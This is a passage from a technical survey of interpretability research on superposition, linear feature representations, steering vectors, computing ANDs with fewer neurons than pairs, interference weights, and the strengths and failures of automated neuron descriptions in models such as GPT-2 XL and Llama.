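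Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested the toy model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with substantial vectors and one with vectors near zero, even though all had the same statistics. These models still stored more features than they had dimensions. Above a critical width, every feature had a substantial vector. That width grows roughly as k log(n/k), where k is now the average number of active features. This is much less than k² because Guo and colleagues measured average error, while Garg and colleagues required every combination to work. Above the critical width, the error falls in proportion to 1/d and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

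There is some evidence that real language models follow a similar rule. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1/d when superposition is strong. In openly available language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a predicted value of 1. However, the paper treats tokens as the features and examines overlaps only in the final matrix that scores the next token. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this analysis doesn't identify what makes loss fall with width in the rest of the network.

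### Are features directions at all?

All of these results assume that features are directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) break it into two conditions. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their vectors, and when a feature is more intense, its vector is longer. The hypothesis also needs a limit on how many features are active, since almost any set of activations can be written as a sum of enough vectors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore requires that a few active features account for each input.

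Probing and steering experiments both support the hypothesis. A linear probe is a dot product, often with a threshold, that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Garg and colleagues cite successful probes for many properties, including the sentiment of a text and the state of a board game. In steering experiments, adding a vector to the activations often changes the output in the intended way. A successful probe shows that the information is linearly available, but not that the network reads it the same way. Steering is stronger evidence because it tests how the network itself responds.

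Hewitt found counterexamples to the conditions on intensity and addition in common language models, with ordinary steering goals such as negative sentiment. One vector steered for four tasks at four strengths, which violates the condition on intensity. The sum of two vectors steered for an unrelated third task, which violates the condition on addition.

I think the second result is weaker evidence against linear storage than it first appears. The same thing happens in the pentagon, where the vectors add perfectly but the network reads the sum of features 1 and 3 as feature 2. So a network can store features linearly and still respond to a sum as if it were something else, because it has more features than dimensions. This doesn't prove that Hewitt's vectors work this way.

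The four strengths are harder to explain. In the toy model, increasing the strength of an added vector can turn an output on but can't turn it off again. A transformer has many more layers, and some neurons in them can cancel the effects of others, so it can respond differently at each strength.

Hewitt's vectors were optimised by gradient descent, and critics may object that they don't resemble the features a network learns in training. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives are no more natural. A common method subtracts the average activations on one set of texts from the average on another, and such averages are odd too. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better. Good steering proves that a vector has the desired effect, but it doesn't prove that the network itself uses the vector to represent the concept. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and invites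 critics to propose a precise definition of naturalness that excludes the counterexamples.

Exceptions to the hypothesis have also arisen without anyone constructing them. Hewitt cites recurrent networks that learned a nonlinear, onion-like representation of position while training on a repetition task, though these networks are quite unlike large language models. The ring in which language models arrange the days of the week is a milder exception. Anthropic argues that a ring can satisfy both conditions, because each day still has its own direction and can vary in intensity along it.

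Ordinary steering vectors are unreliable too. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, notes that the same vector can work on one input and fail on another. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts could be broken down into the matching features of a sparse autoencoder. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, although the autoencoder's dictionary could be at fault instead of the steering vectors. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better for behaviours whose activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. Researchers can therefore check how well a single direction describes a behaviour before relying on that direction.

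## Computing with more features than neurons

The toy model of storage only had to copy its input. A real MLP layer computes new features from those it receives, for example by detecting that "social" comes just before "security". This is a logical AND, because the new feature is present only if both old ones are. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute the AND of every pair among m binary features. For m = 1,000, there are 499,500 pairs.

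### One neuron per pair, or many pairs per neuron

The neuron-aligned method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes

ReLU(x_a + x_b − 1).

The output is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. It is correct for every input, but the layer needs 499,500 neurons.

In the distributed method, each neuron sums a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are active. To find the AND of a and b, a later layer averages the activations of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

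Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each reads any given feature with probability p = 0.05. A typical neuron then reads 50 features and fires for any of 1,225 pairs, so it is extremely polysemantic. Any two features share about 25 neurons, since 10,000 × 0.05² = 25. If a and b are the only active features, all the neurons they share output exactly 1, so their average is also 1.

Suppose that a and some third feature c are active, but b isn't. About one in 20 of the neurons shared by a and b also reads c. These neurons detect two active features and output 1, so the reading for "a and b" is about 0.05 instead of 0. Each additional active feature adds to this error. The table shows the average reading for one pair as the total number of active features rises.

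| Active features in total | Both a and b active (correct: 1) | Only one of them active (correct: 0) | Neither active (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 21 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

With 21 active features, a pair with only one active member gives a readout of 1.00, the same as a pair with both members active and nothing else. The method has therefore failed by the time only 2% of the features are active.

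Smaller subsets would reduce this noise but leave fewer neurons to average over. At p = 0.01, two features share only one neuron on average, and more than a third of pairs share none. To halve p and still have 25 shared neurons per pair, we need four times as many neurons. The number of neurons therefore grows with the inverse square of the error we accept.

Some pairs share fewer neurons than average by chance. In the example, about a hundred of the 499,500 pairs share fewer than ten, and their readings are much noisier. To keep every reading within ε of the correct value, Hänni and colleagues give each pair about log⁴ m shared neurons. They prove that if the number of active features stays below a fixed limit, a layer with about log⁸ m / ε² neurons is wide enough for large m. This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs.

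However, the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer neurons than pairs at realistic sizes. For m = 1,000, log⁸ m is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. If we ignore constant factors and accept an error of 0.1, the formula gives fewer than one neuron per pair only above about 400,000 features. A layer can do better than the guarantee if it is allowed to get a few pairs wrong, as in the 10,000-neuron example.

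Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable. To read "a and b", we add the neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign and subtract those whose weights have opposite signs. If only one feature is active, both groups respond equally on average and cancel. If both are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, which leaves a positive difference. Since the ANDs are readable even in a layer that was never trained, a probe that can read a combination of features is weak evidence that the network uses that combination.

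### How few neurons are enough?

In the example, the features arrive separately and a separate set of readout weights recovers each AND, but in a transformer, the inputs come from a residual stream that many features share, and the outputs go back into it. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, therefore required the inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition. Their network computes a list of m' ANDs, which need not include every pair of features.

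They prove a lower limit on network size by counting. A network of fixed size can compute different lists only if its parameters differ, so it needs enough bits of parameters to give each possible list its own setting, or about m' log m' bits. If the layers are square matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, the network needs at least about √(m' log m') neurons per layer. For all 499,500 pairs in a specified order, the limit is about 8.7 million bits, or 1.1 million weights of 8 bits each. A single square matrix with that many weights would connect layers of about 1,045 neurons.

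The limit holds for any activation function, so it also applies to gated neurons. It holds even if the network is wrong on some fraction of inputs. But it is weaker if the outputs can be in any order, because much of the information being counted comes from their order.

Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m' · log m' neurons per layer. When each feature appears in only a few ANDs, they assign each AND a random group of neurons and send both input features to every neuron in the group. With a bias of −1, the group fires only if both features are present, apart from noise where groups overlap. The network then averages over each group, re-encodes the results and rounds away the remaining noise. Adler and Shavit call these groups output channels, and report that later work found them in small, normally trained networks. When a feature appears in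 many ANDs, they instead give it a reusable random code, as Hänni and colleagues do.

| Construction | Neurons needed, ignoring constants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | m' | Exact on every 0/1 input |
| Random subsets, separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | log⁸ m / ε² | Within ε if few features are active |
| Random subsets, superposed inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | √m / ε², times powers of log m | Within ε if few features are active |
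| Everything superposed (Adler and Shavit) | √m' · log m' | Exact if few features are active |

The random-subset layers seem to fall below the lower limit only because the count leaves out the readout weights. Each of the 499,500 outputs has its own list of neurons to average, and most of the information is in those lists.

The limit also means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas the number they can store grows exponentially with n. Estimates of how many features fit into a space are therefore a poor guide to how many a layer can compute.

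The narrow networks compute a different function from the wide one. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the wide network's output for each pair bends along its own boundary, x_a + x_b = 1. A network with a single hidden layer needs a separate ReLU neuron for each bend, so it needs at least 499,500 neurons to match the wide network everywhere. On inputs of 0 and 1 with few active features, the random-subset layer approximates the wide network, and Adler and Shavit's deeper network matches it exactly. The bound on the deeper network's width includes a factor of v · 2^v for v active features, and going from 2 to 10 active features multiplies that factor by 1,280.

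The restriction on active features probably can't be dropped. Adler and Shavit point out that computing the ANDs for every input with a single layer of fewer than about m'/log m' neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely believed claim about how hard it is to find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection. A network with a neuron for each combination and a network without them can therefore give the same outputs on all the text they were trained on, but different outputs on inputs that combine many features at once.

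### Noise over several layers

Small errors in one layer carry over into the next. To prevent them from building up, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors. A network of width about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, can then run a computation m features wide through many steps. If real networks corrected errors this way, slightly disturbing their activations should barely change their outputs. Heimersheim and Mendel found such plateaus in GPT-2 small, and Hänni and colleagues consider them weak evidence for error correction.

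*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) explains where noise comes from when a network packs many small, separate circuits into the same neurons. An active circuit leaks some of its signal into inactive circuits that share neurons with it. The inactive circuits' weights still process this signal and pass it back to the active circuits in the next layer. An earlier version of the framework underestimated how fast these errors grow.

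The returning noise first appears in the second layer, so a toy model with one layer of computation never has to deal with it. In the revised construction, each circuit uses only a small fraction of the neurons, and any two circuits share at most one. The number of circuits that fit is then roughly

D² / (z²d²),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where D is the width of the network, d the width of each circuit and z the number of circuits active at once.

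*Rotations in Superposition*, a later post in the same series, tests the construction with weights set by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector once per layer for six layers, but only if an on/off signal α is on. A single ReLU that computes 2α − 1 correctly returns 1 when α is 1, but it doubles any noise in α, so six layers would multiply the noise by 64. The circuits therefore use two ReLUs to build a step function that suppresses small errors. Two of each circuit's four neurons only preserve the on/off signal.

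With D = 1,000 and d = 4, there is room for 250 circuits if each has its own neurons. The asymptotic formula, ignoring constants and with one circuit active, suggests room for 62,500, or 250 times as many. In practice, it was already hard to fit about 500, only twice as many, without noise overwhelming the computation within a few layers. Better error correction might keep those circuits stable for longer, but according to the post, fitting in many more seems unlikely. The construction is general and not the most compact way to do rotations, so 500 isn't a limit on what training could find.

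### What small trained networks learn

A hand-built construction proves that a solution exists, but training may find a different one or none. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that a small network trained on the pairwise-AND task learned to compute the ANDs in superposition, but with every neuron contributing to every output. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, only the neurons that read both members of a pair contribute to its AND. Linsefors expects that computation in superposition over several layers requires each circuit to use few neurons, so the dense solution may work only when no second layer amplifies its noise.

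Another small model seemed to show an even simpler case. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 separate functions, each the ReLU of one input. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. This looked like computation in superposition, and people called it compressed computation.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to a flaw in the set-up. The model's noisy residual stream mixed the inputs with one another, which had the same effect as adding a fixed mixture of the inputs, described by a mixing matrix, to the network's target outputs. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting this mixture as well as by computing ReLUs.

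To separate the two, the researchers split the training objective into a ReLU part and a mixing part. The network's advantage grew as they made the mixing matrix larger and disappeared when they removed it. The trained neurons also pointed mostly along the 50 directions associated with the matrix's largest eigenvalues. A solution derived from the mixing matrix alone reproduced the general pattern of losses but performed worse than the trained network. Removing the matrix provides the most convincing evidence because it changes the suspected cause directly. Other tasks may still produce real computation in superposition, but this model can no longer serve as an example of it.

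### Interference in the weights

Superposition also adds unwanted connections between features. In the pentagon from the toy model, the task is to copy each feature to its own output, so each feature needs a connection only to itself. But multiplying the compressing and restoring matrices also gives weights of 0.31 between neighbouring features and −0.81 between non-neighbouring ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. They arise because the network has too few dimensions to represent its ideal connections exactly.

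Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. The first definition counts as interference any difference between the network's weights and those of an ideal network with room for every feature. The second is based on how the loss changes when a single connection is removed. The connection is useful if the loss rises, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points and compared their weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Useful and interference weights can't always be told apart by size alone. In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size for a feature representing base64, a way of writing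 binary data as text. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap by giving a toy model more complicated connections to learn.

Testing every connection is impractical in a large model, since 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tried to identify useful connections with measures that take less computation, such as a connection's average effect or how often it has an effect. They describe their note as preliminary and say they have low confidence in its claims.

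In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this question in a trained one-layer transformer. They scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. They also cite an earlier finding that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the connected features never occurred together. A large weight between two features is therefore poor evidence that the model ever uses the connection.

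The same problem can affect neurons that each respond to a single feature. A neuron influences another in a later layer by adding its output vector to the residual stream, and the strength of the connection is the dot product of that vector with the later neuron's input weights. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons across all the layers, so many of these dot products will be nonzero by accident, and the connections between interpretable neurons may not be interpretable.

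### Do language models compute this way?

The best evidence that transformers compute with more features than neurons comes from two-word phrases. There are far more such phrases than neurons, but at most one can end at any position because each token has only one immediate predecessor. These conditions are ideal for the distributed method, which needs many possible combinations with few active at once.

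Gurnee and colleagues studied phrases, along with programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons from a layer. If a probe with k = 1 detects a feature well, a single neuron may represent it. If detection is poor at k = 1 but good with several neurons, the feature is probably distributed. They scored the probes with the F1 measure, which is high only if a probe finds most cases and gives few false positives.

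The early-layer neurons that jointly represent "social security" resemble those in the AND construction, because each neuron detects many phrases and the overlap between several neurons identifies a single phrase.

A successful probe can't prove that the network performs this computation, since random layers also make combinations readable. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a probe limited to a few neurons has a harder time finding patterns the network doesn't use. They also have evidence from the weights. In toy models, neurons that compute in superposition tend to have large input weights and negative biases, which keep them off until several of their inputs are present together. This pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the Pythia models' MLP layers than in the rest. Random layers probably wouldn't show such a difference, so the weights are better evidence than the probes alone,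 although they are still indirect evidence.

The Pythia models use ungated neurons. A gated neuron can compute an AND without a bias, because its gate can respond to one feature and its up projection to the other, and the product of the two is large only when both features are present. In principle, this makes it easy to dedicate a neuron to a pair of features. But there are still far too many two-word phrases for each to have its own neuron, and single neurons capture such phrases poorly in recent models too.

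Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, and gave four reasons for this in November 2026. Her claim is about well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

Her first two reasons are that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, as her work on toy models suggested, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. The stream carries the results of every earlier layer in a vector that is usually several times narrower than a single MLP layer. If a network can function with only a limited amount of noise, superposition is best used where it saves the most space. Linsefors also thinks that correcting the extra errors is probably not worthwhile. This is plausible, since the rotation circuits used half their neurons to protect one on/off signal.

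These arguments are weakest for shallow computations. The noise that ruined the rotations built up over several layers, but a network can detect a two-word phrase in one layer and use the result soon afterwards. Interference also depends on how many circuits are active at once, and very few phrase detectors may be. A network could therefore superpose its phrase detectors without superposing its longer computations. This would fit the difference Gurnee and colleagues found between early and later layers.

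Linsefors's remaining reason comes from trained models. VPD, a method published by the interpretability company Goodfire, breaks a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which should matter only for some inputs. If an MLP layer performed many more separate computations than it has neurons, we would expect VPD to find more pieces than neurons, but Linsefors reports that it found fewer in use. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq described a similar early result for models such as GPT-2 small, whose layers rarely seemed to have more pieces than neurons. He guessed that much wider models have more circuits per neuron, but doubted that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit.

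This is the most direct evidence for her view, because it concerns what trained weights contain rather than what it would be sensible for them to contain. But it depends on the decomposition being accurate. A method that favours few pieces could merge several rare computations into one, or miss those that its text sample rarely triggers. A low count is therefore less informative about rare phrases and facts, where superposition would be most useful, than about common computations.

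Facts pose the obvious problem for her view, since language models seem to store many more facts than they have neurons. *Rotations in Superposition* tentatively suggests that looking up different facts need not require independent computations. The lookups for the Eiffel Tower's city and France's capital both return "Paris", so they can use the same neurons, as parts of one general circuit for text that continues with "Paris". A neuron in that circuit would respond to many subjects but always promote the same answer. Someone who looked only at its inputs might call it polysemantic, although its effect on the output is simple.

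*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, which doesn't require shared answers. It shows how to build a gated layer that stores facts without training. Each fact is a pair of vectors, a key such as "France" and a value such as "Paris". The two matrices that read the input are random, and only the down projection is calculated from the facts. The layer counts as storing a fact if, given the key, its output has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other.

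This is a much easier standard than the one Hänni and colleagues set for ANDs. The errors may be large, as long as the right answer ranks first. Only one key is present at a time, so facts don't interfere by being active together. Under these conditions, the number of parameters needed for F facts grows only as F log F, which is the best possible rate. A gated neuron in a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream has about 12,000 weights, enough for hundreds of facts per neuron if we ignore constant factors. Earlier studies found that trained language models also store facts at close to this rate.

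Because the gates in Garcia and colleagues' layer are random, no neuron belongs to a particular fact or answer. Deleting neurons can therefore test the two accounts. If facts with the same answer share neurons, deleting the ones shared by facts whose answer is Paris should damage many of those facts and few whose answer is Rome. If a model stores facts as Garcia and colleagues' layer does, deleting a few neurons should slightly weaken facts of every kind. Their construction proves that a gated layer can store facts in this distributed way and that a transformer block can use them, but it doesn't show whether training produces the same arrangement.

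## Describing a neuron by what makes it fire

The most common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This works well if the neuron carries a single feature. If the neuron takes part in many features, as in the AND construction, its texts may have nothing in common. The search can also fail even when a short description of the neuron exists.

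### Describe, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this work with three language models. The subject model, whose neurons they wanted to describe, was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the other two roles, explainer and simulator. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, set out the procedure:

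1. Run the subject model on 50,000 texts and find the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Have the explainer write a short description of the neuron from these texts and the activation at each token.
3. Give the simulator the description and some new text, without the activations. For each token, it predicts an activation on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones.

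The simulator's prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it gives each. If s_t is the predicted activation at token t, a_t is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages, the score is the correlation coefficient

r = Σ(s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √[Σ(s_t − s̄)² · Σ(a_t − ā)²].

A score of 1 means the predicted and actual activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Most neurons fire rarely, so random text contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random texts.

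The score depends mainly on strong activations. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to French and weakly to Python code, and its description is just "French text":

| Tokens | Number of tokens | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Python code | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.96, although the description misses half of the tokens on which the neuron fires.

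A second measure, the ablation score, tests whether a description captures the part of the neuron's behavior that affects the subject model's output. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average. It is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one that is no better than the average. This takes much more computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

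### The case against neurons

Two years earlier, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had found a serious problem with top-activating texts. They had people read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each "neuron" in BERT, an early language model from Google. These "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer, not hidden units of an MLP.

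The apparent meaning of a coordinate changed with the dataset. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket. Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

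Random directions produced patterns just as often. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic whether or not the direction is meaningful. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so a different dataset gives different neighbours. The annotators also averaged different numbers of patterns per set, from 0.56 to 1.6.

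Some directions did have a stable meaning. For each pair of a common word and a coordinate, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the coordinate increased. Within one dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets.

Since the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, these results are weak evidence about MLP neurons. But a narrow dataset can mislead researchers about any kind of unit. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the problem by using the Pile, which combines many sources, and by studying neurons that promote a particular next token. The top texts it used came from at least two of the Pile's sources, but the paper concedes the illusion could still occur.

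Bills and colleagues then applied their procedure to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. The average score was only 0.151, and scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger subject models. According to OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting". Some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's descriptions, since people wrote better ones and scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt.

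Even the best descriptions did poorly in a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit a description, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire and checked whether the description covered them.

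The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings that made the neurons fire. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues treated any activation above zero as firing, so weak activations counted against a description as much as strong ones. A higher threshold might have raised the 50% figure but could only have lowered the 64% figure.

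Huang and colleagues explain how a description can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five top-activating texts, which wouldn't reveal the error, and five random ones. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that the random texts would reveal it.

They also tested whether the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They swapped the activations of groups of neurons in this way, using tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, swapping neurons selected by their descriptions had no more effect than swapping randomly selected ones. Swapping neurons whose activations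 closely tracked the concept in the test sentences had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect.

This result is evidence of two separate problems. The first is a fault in the method, since the descriptions failed to identify neurons that mattered. The second would remain even with better descriptions of individual neurons, because Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, and even the smaller effective groups contained hundreds of neurons.

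Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported the lowest ratings for neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. One of the researchers then rated neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which were which. The rubric awarded up to 14 points for confidence in an interpretation, its fit with the activating tokens and the effects on the output, and its specificity. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

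Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one examines only the texts that activate them most strongly, so Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activations. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They also had Anthropic's model Claude predict which tokens a neuron promoted, using a description of the neuron. Claude was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

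Looking only at top activations therefore can't explain these ratings. Confusing the two poles can't explain them either, because ReLU neurons have only one. But a single person rated only 162 neurons and features, and the model was tiny, so the median of 0 is weak evidence about the neurons of large models.

### Better automatic descriptions

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used a similar procedure on all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are gated. They work at Transluce, a research organisation. They made several changes:

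- They collected top texts separately for each pole, from a mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations.
- They highlighted the strongly activating tokens within the text. The older format, which put a number beside every token, broke up the text and led to worse descriptions.
- They generated 25 descriptions for each pole and kept the one with the highest score.
- They trained a smaller model to act as the simulator, and trained the explainer on descriptions that had scored well.

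On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average. Descriptions by a human expert, one of the researchers, scored 0.55. The expert wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, so the comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions.

Choi and colleagues' average score was about four times Bills and colleagues' 0.151, but they used a specially trained simulator, a different subject model and different texts, so the two studies can't show how much the descriptions themselves improved. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a general-purpose model as the simulator, the average fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. They acknowledge that a specially trained simulator can learn to exploit patterns in the wording that mean nothing to people.

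Descriptions also became cheaper. Choi and colleagues spent about $0.046 per neuron. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million autoencoder features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Other researchers have let the explainer run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system for image models in which the explainer proposes a hypothesis, generates or edits images to test it, and uses the results to plan its next experiment. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to experiment on the neurons of a large language model. The resulting descriptions could be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage rather than in random text.

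### Why descriptions fail

Some descriptions fail because they are based only on the strongest activations. In the rotated code from the first section, French text and Python code each activate neuron 1 at 0.71. A Python program with French comments contains both features, so it activates the neuron at 1.41. If the collection has enough such programs, they will fill the list of top texts, and "Python code with French comments" will seem a precise description, even though it is wrong for nearly everything else that activates the neuron.

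Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a similar problem in image models. The highest activations accounted for only a very small share of a neuron's causal effect, and the inputs that caused lower activations were often very different from those that caused the highest. The top 20 of 50,000 texts are only 0.04% of them, so even quite strong activations can be missing from the list, and the finding doesn't mean that weak activations matter most. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large influence on an answer sometimes had activations outside the range their descriptions covered.

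Merging the two poles can also spoil a description. Choi and colleagues found a neuron whose most negative activations occurred on places in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and whose most positive activations occurred on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra". Each pole has a simple description, but a list that ignored the sign would mix west with east. This problem affects gated models, so it can't explain the low scores in GPT-2 XL, whose neurons are ungated.

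A tool can also analyze the wrong part of the text. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it used only the text before the activating token. A transformer has no access to later tokens either, but it is trained to predict them, so the text that follows can show what the neuron does.

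Narrow datasets cause failures like the one with BERT's coordinate 221, which seemed to mean something different in each collection of texts. A broader mixture of texts makes this less likely, though it may still lack examples of a neuron's rare uses.

Sometimes the explainer misses the pattern even when it has the right evidence. Choi and colleagues generated five descriptions of one neuron in Llama's last layer. Four of them, including "specific terms related to technical information", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. A researcher who had generated only one description would probably have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable.

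Vague wording makes errors harder to detect, because a description with several possible meanings is difficult to prove wrong. More than 30% of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

None of these repairs will help if the feature is distributed and each neuron that carries it also carries unrelated features. In the superposed code, neuron 1's activation is −0.5 for both Python and baseball. Separating the poles and collecting more text would only confirm that its negative pole responds to both. Neuron 2 distinguishes them, with an activation of 0.87 for Python and −0.87 for baseball, so a description of how Python is represented has to include both neurons.

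Bricken and colleagues found examples of this in their one-layer model. One direction responded specifically to Hebrew text, but they searched for a neuron with Hebrew letters in its top texts and found none. Another direction responded to DNA sequences. The neuron that contributed most to that direction had no DNA in its top texts, so a description based on those texts would have left out one of the features the neuron helped to represent.

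### How to tell the causes apart

When a description fails, we can first check whether the method is the cause by improving it and describing the same neuron again. This means treating each pole separately, sampling from a broad collection of texts across the whole range of activations, including the text after each activating token, and generating many descriptions. The final description should then be tested on new texts, with false positives and false negatives counted separately. If it passes, the method caused the earlier failure. For example, the word-fragment neuron's score rose from near zero to 0.86 without any change to the neuron.

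If the description still fails, we can keep the method fixed and change the unit. Bills and colleagues did this in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, moving from single neurons to directions chosen to be easy to describe. To find each direction, they alternated between writing a description of its activations and adjusting the direction to fit the simulator's predictions. The average score was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could write descriptions that scored well when the unit was suitable, which suggests that its limits as an explainer don't fully account for the neurons' low scores.

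However, this comparison is biased because the search optimised the directions for the same score used to evaluate them. The search could find a direction that is easy to describe but that the network never uses. In a fairer test, researchers would choose a feature in advance, such as Hebrew text, and compare how well the best single neuron and the best small group of neurons detect it in new text.

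Such a test needs random groups as a control. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the concepts in their 300 descriptions. With one neuron, the probes reached an F1 score of 0.60 when the neuron had the matching description and 0.29 when it was chosen at random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. Because a random group does almost as well as the chosen one, the improvement from adding neurons isn't enough to show that a concept is distributed over the chosen group.

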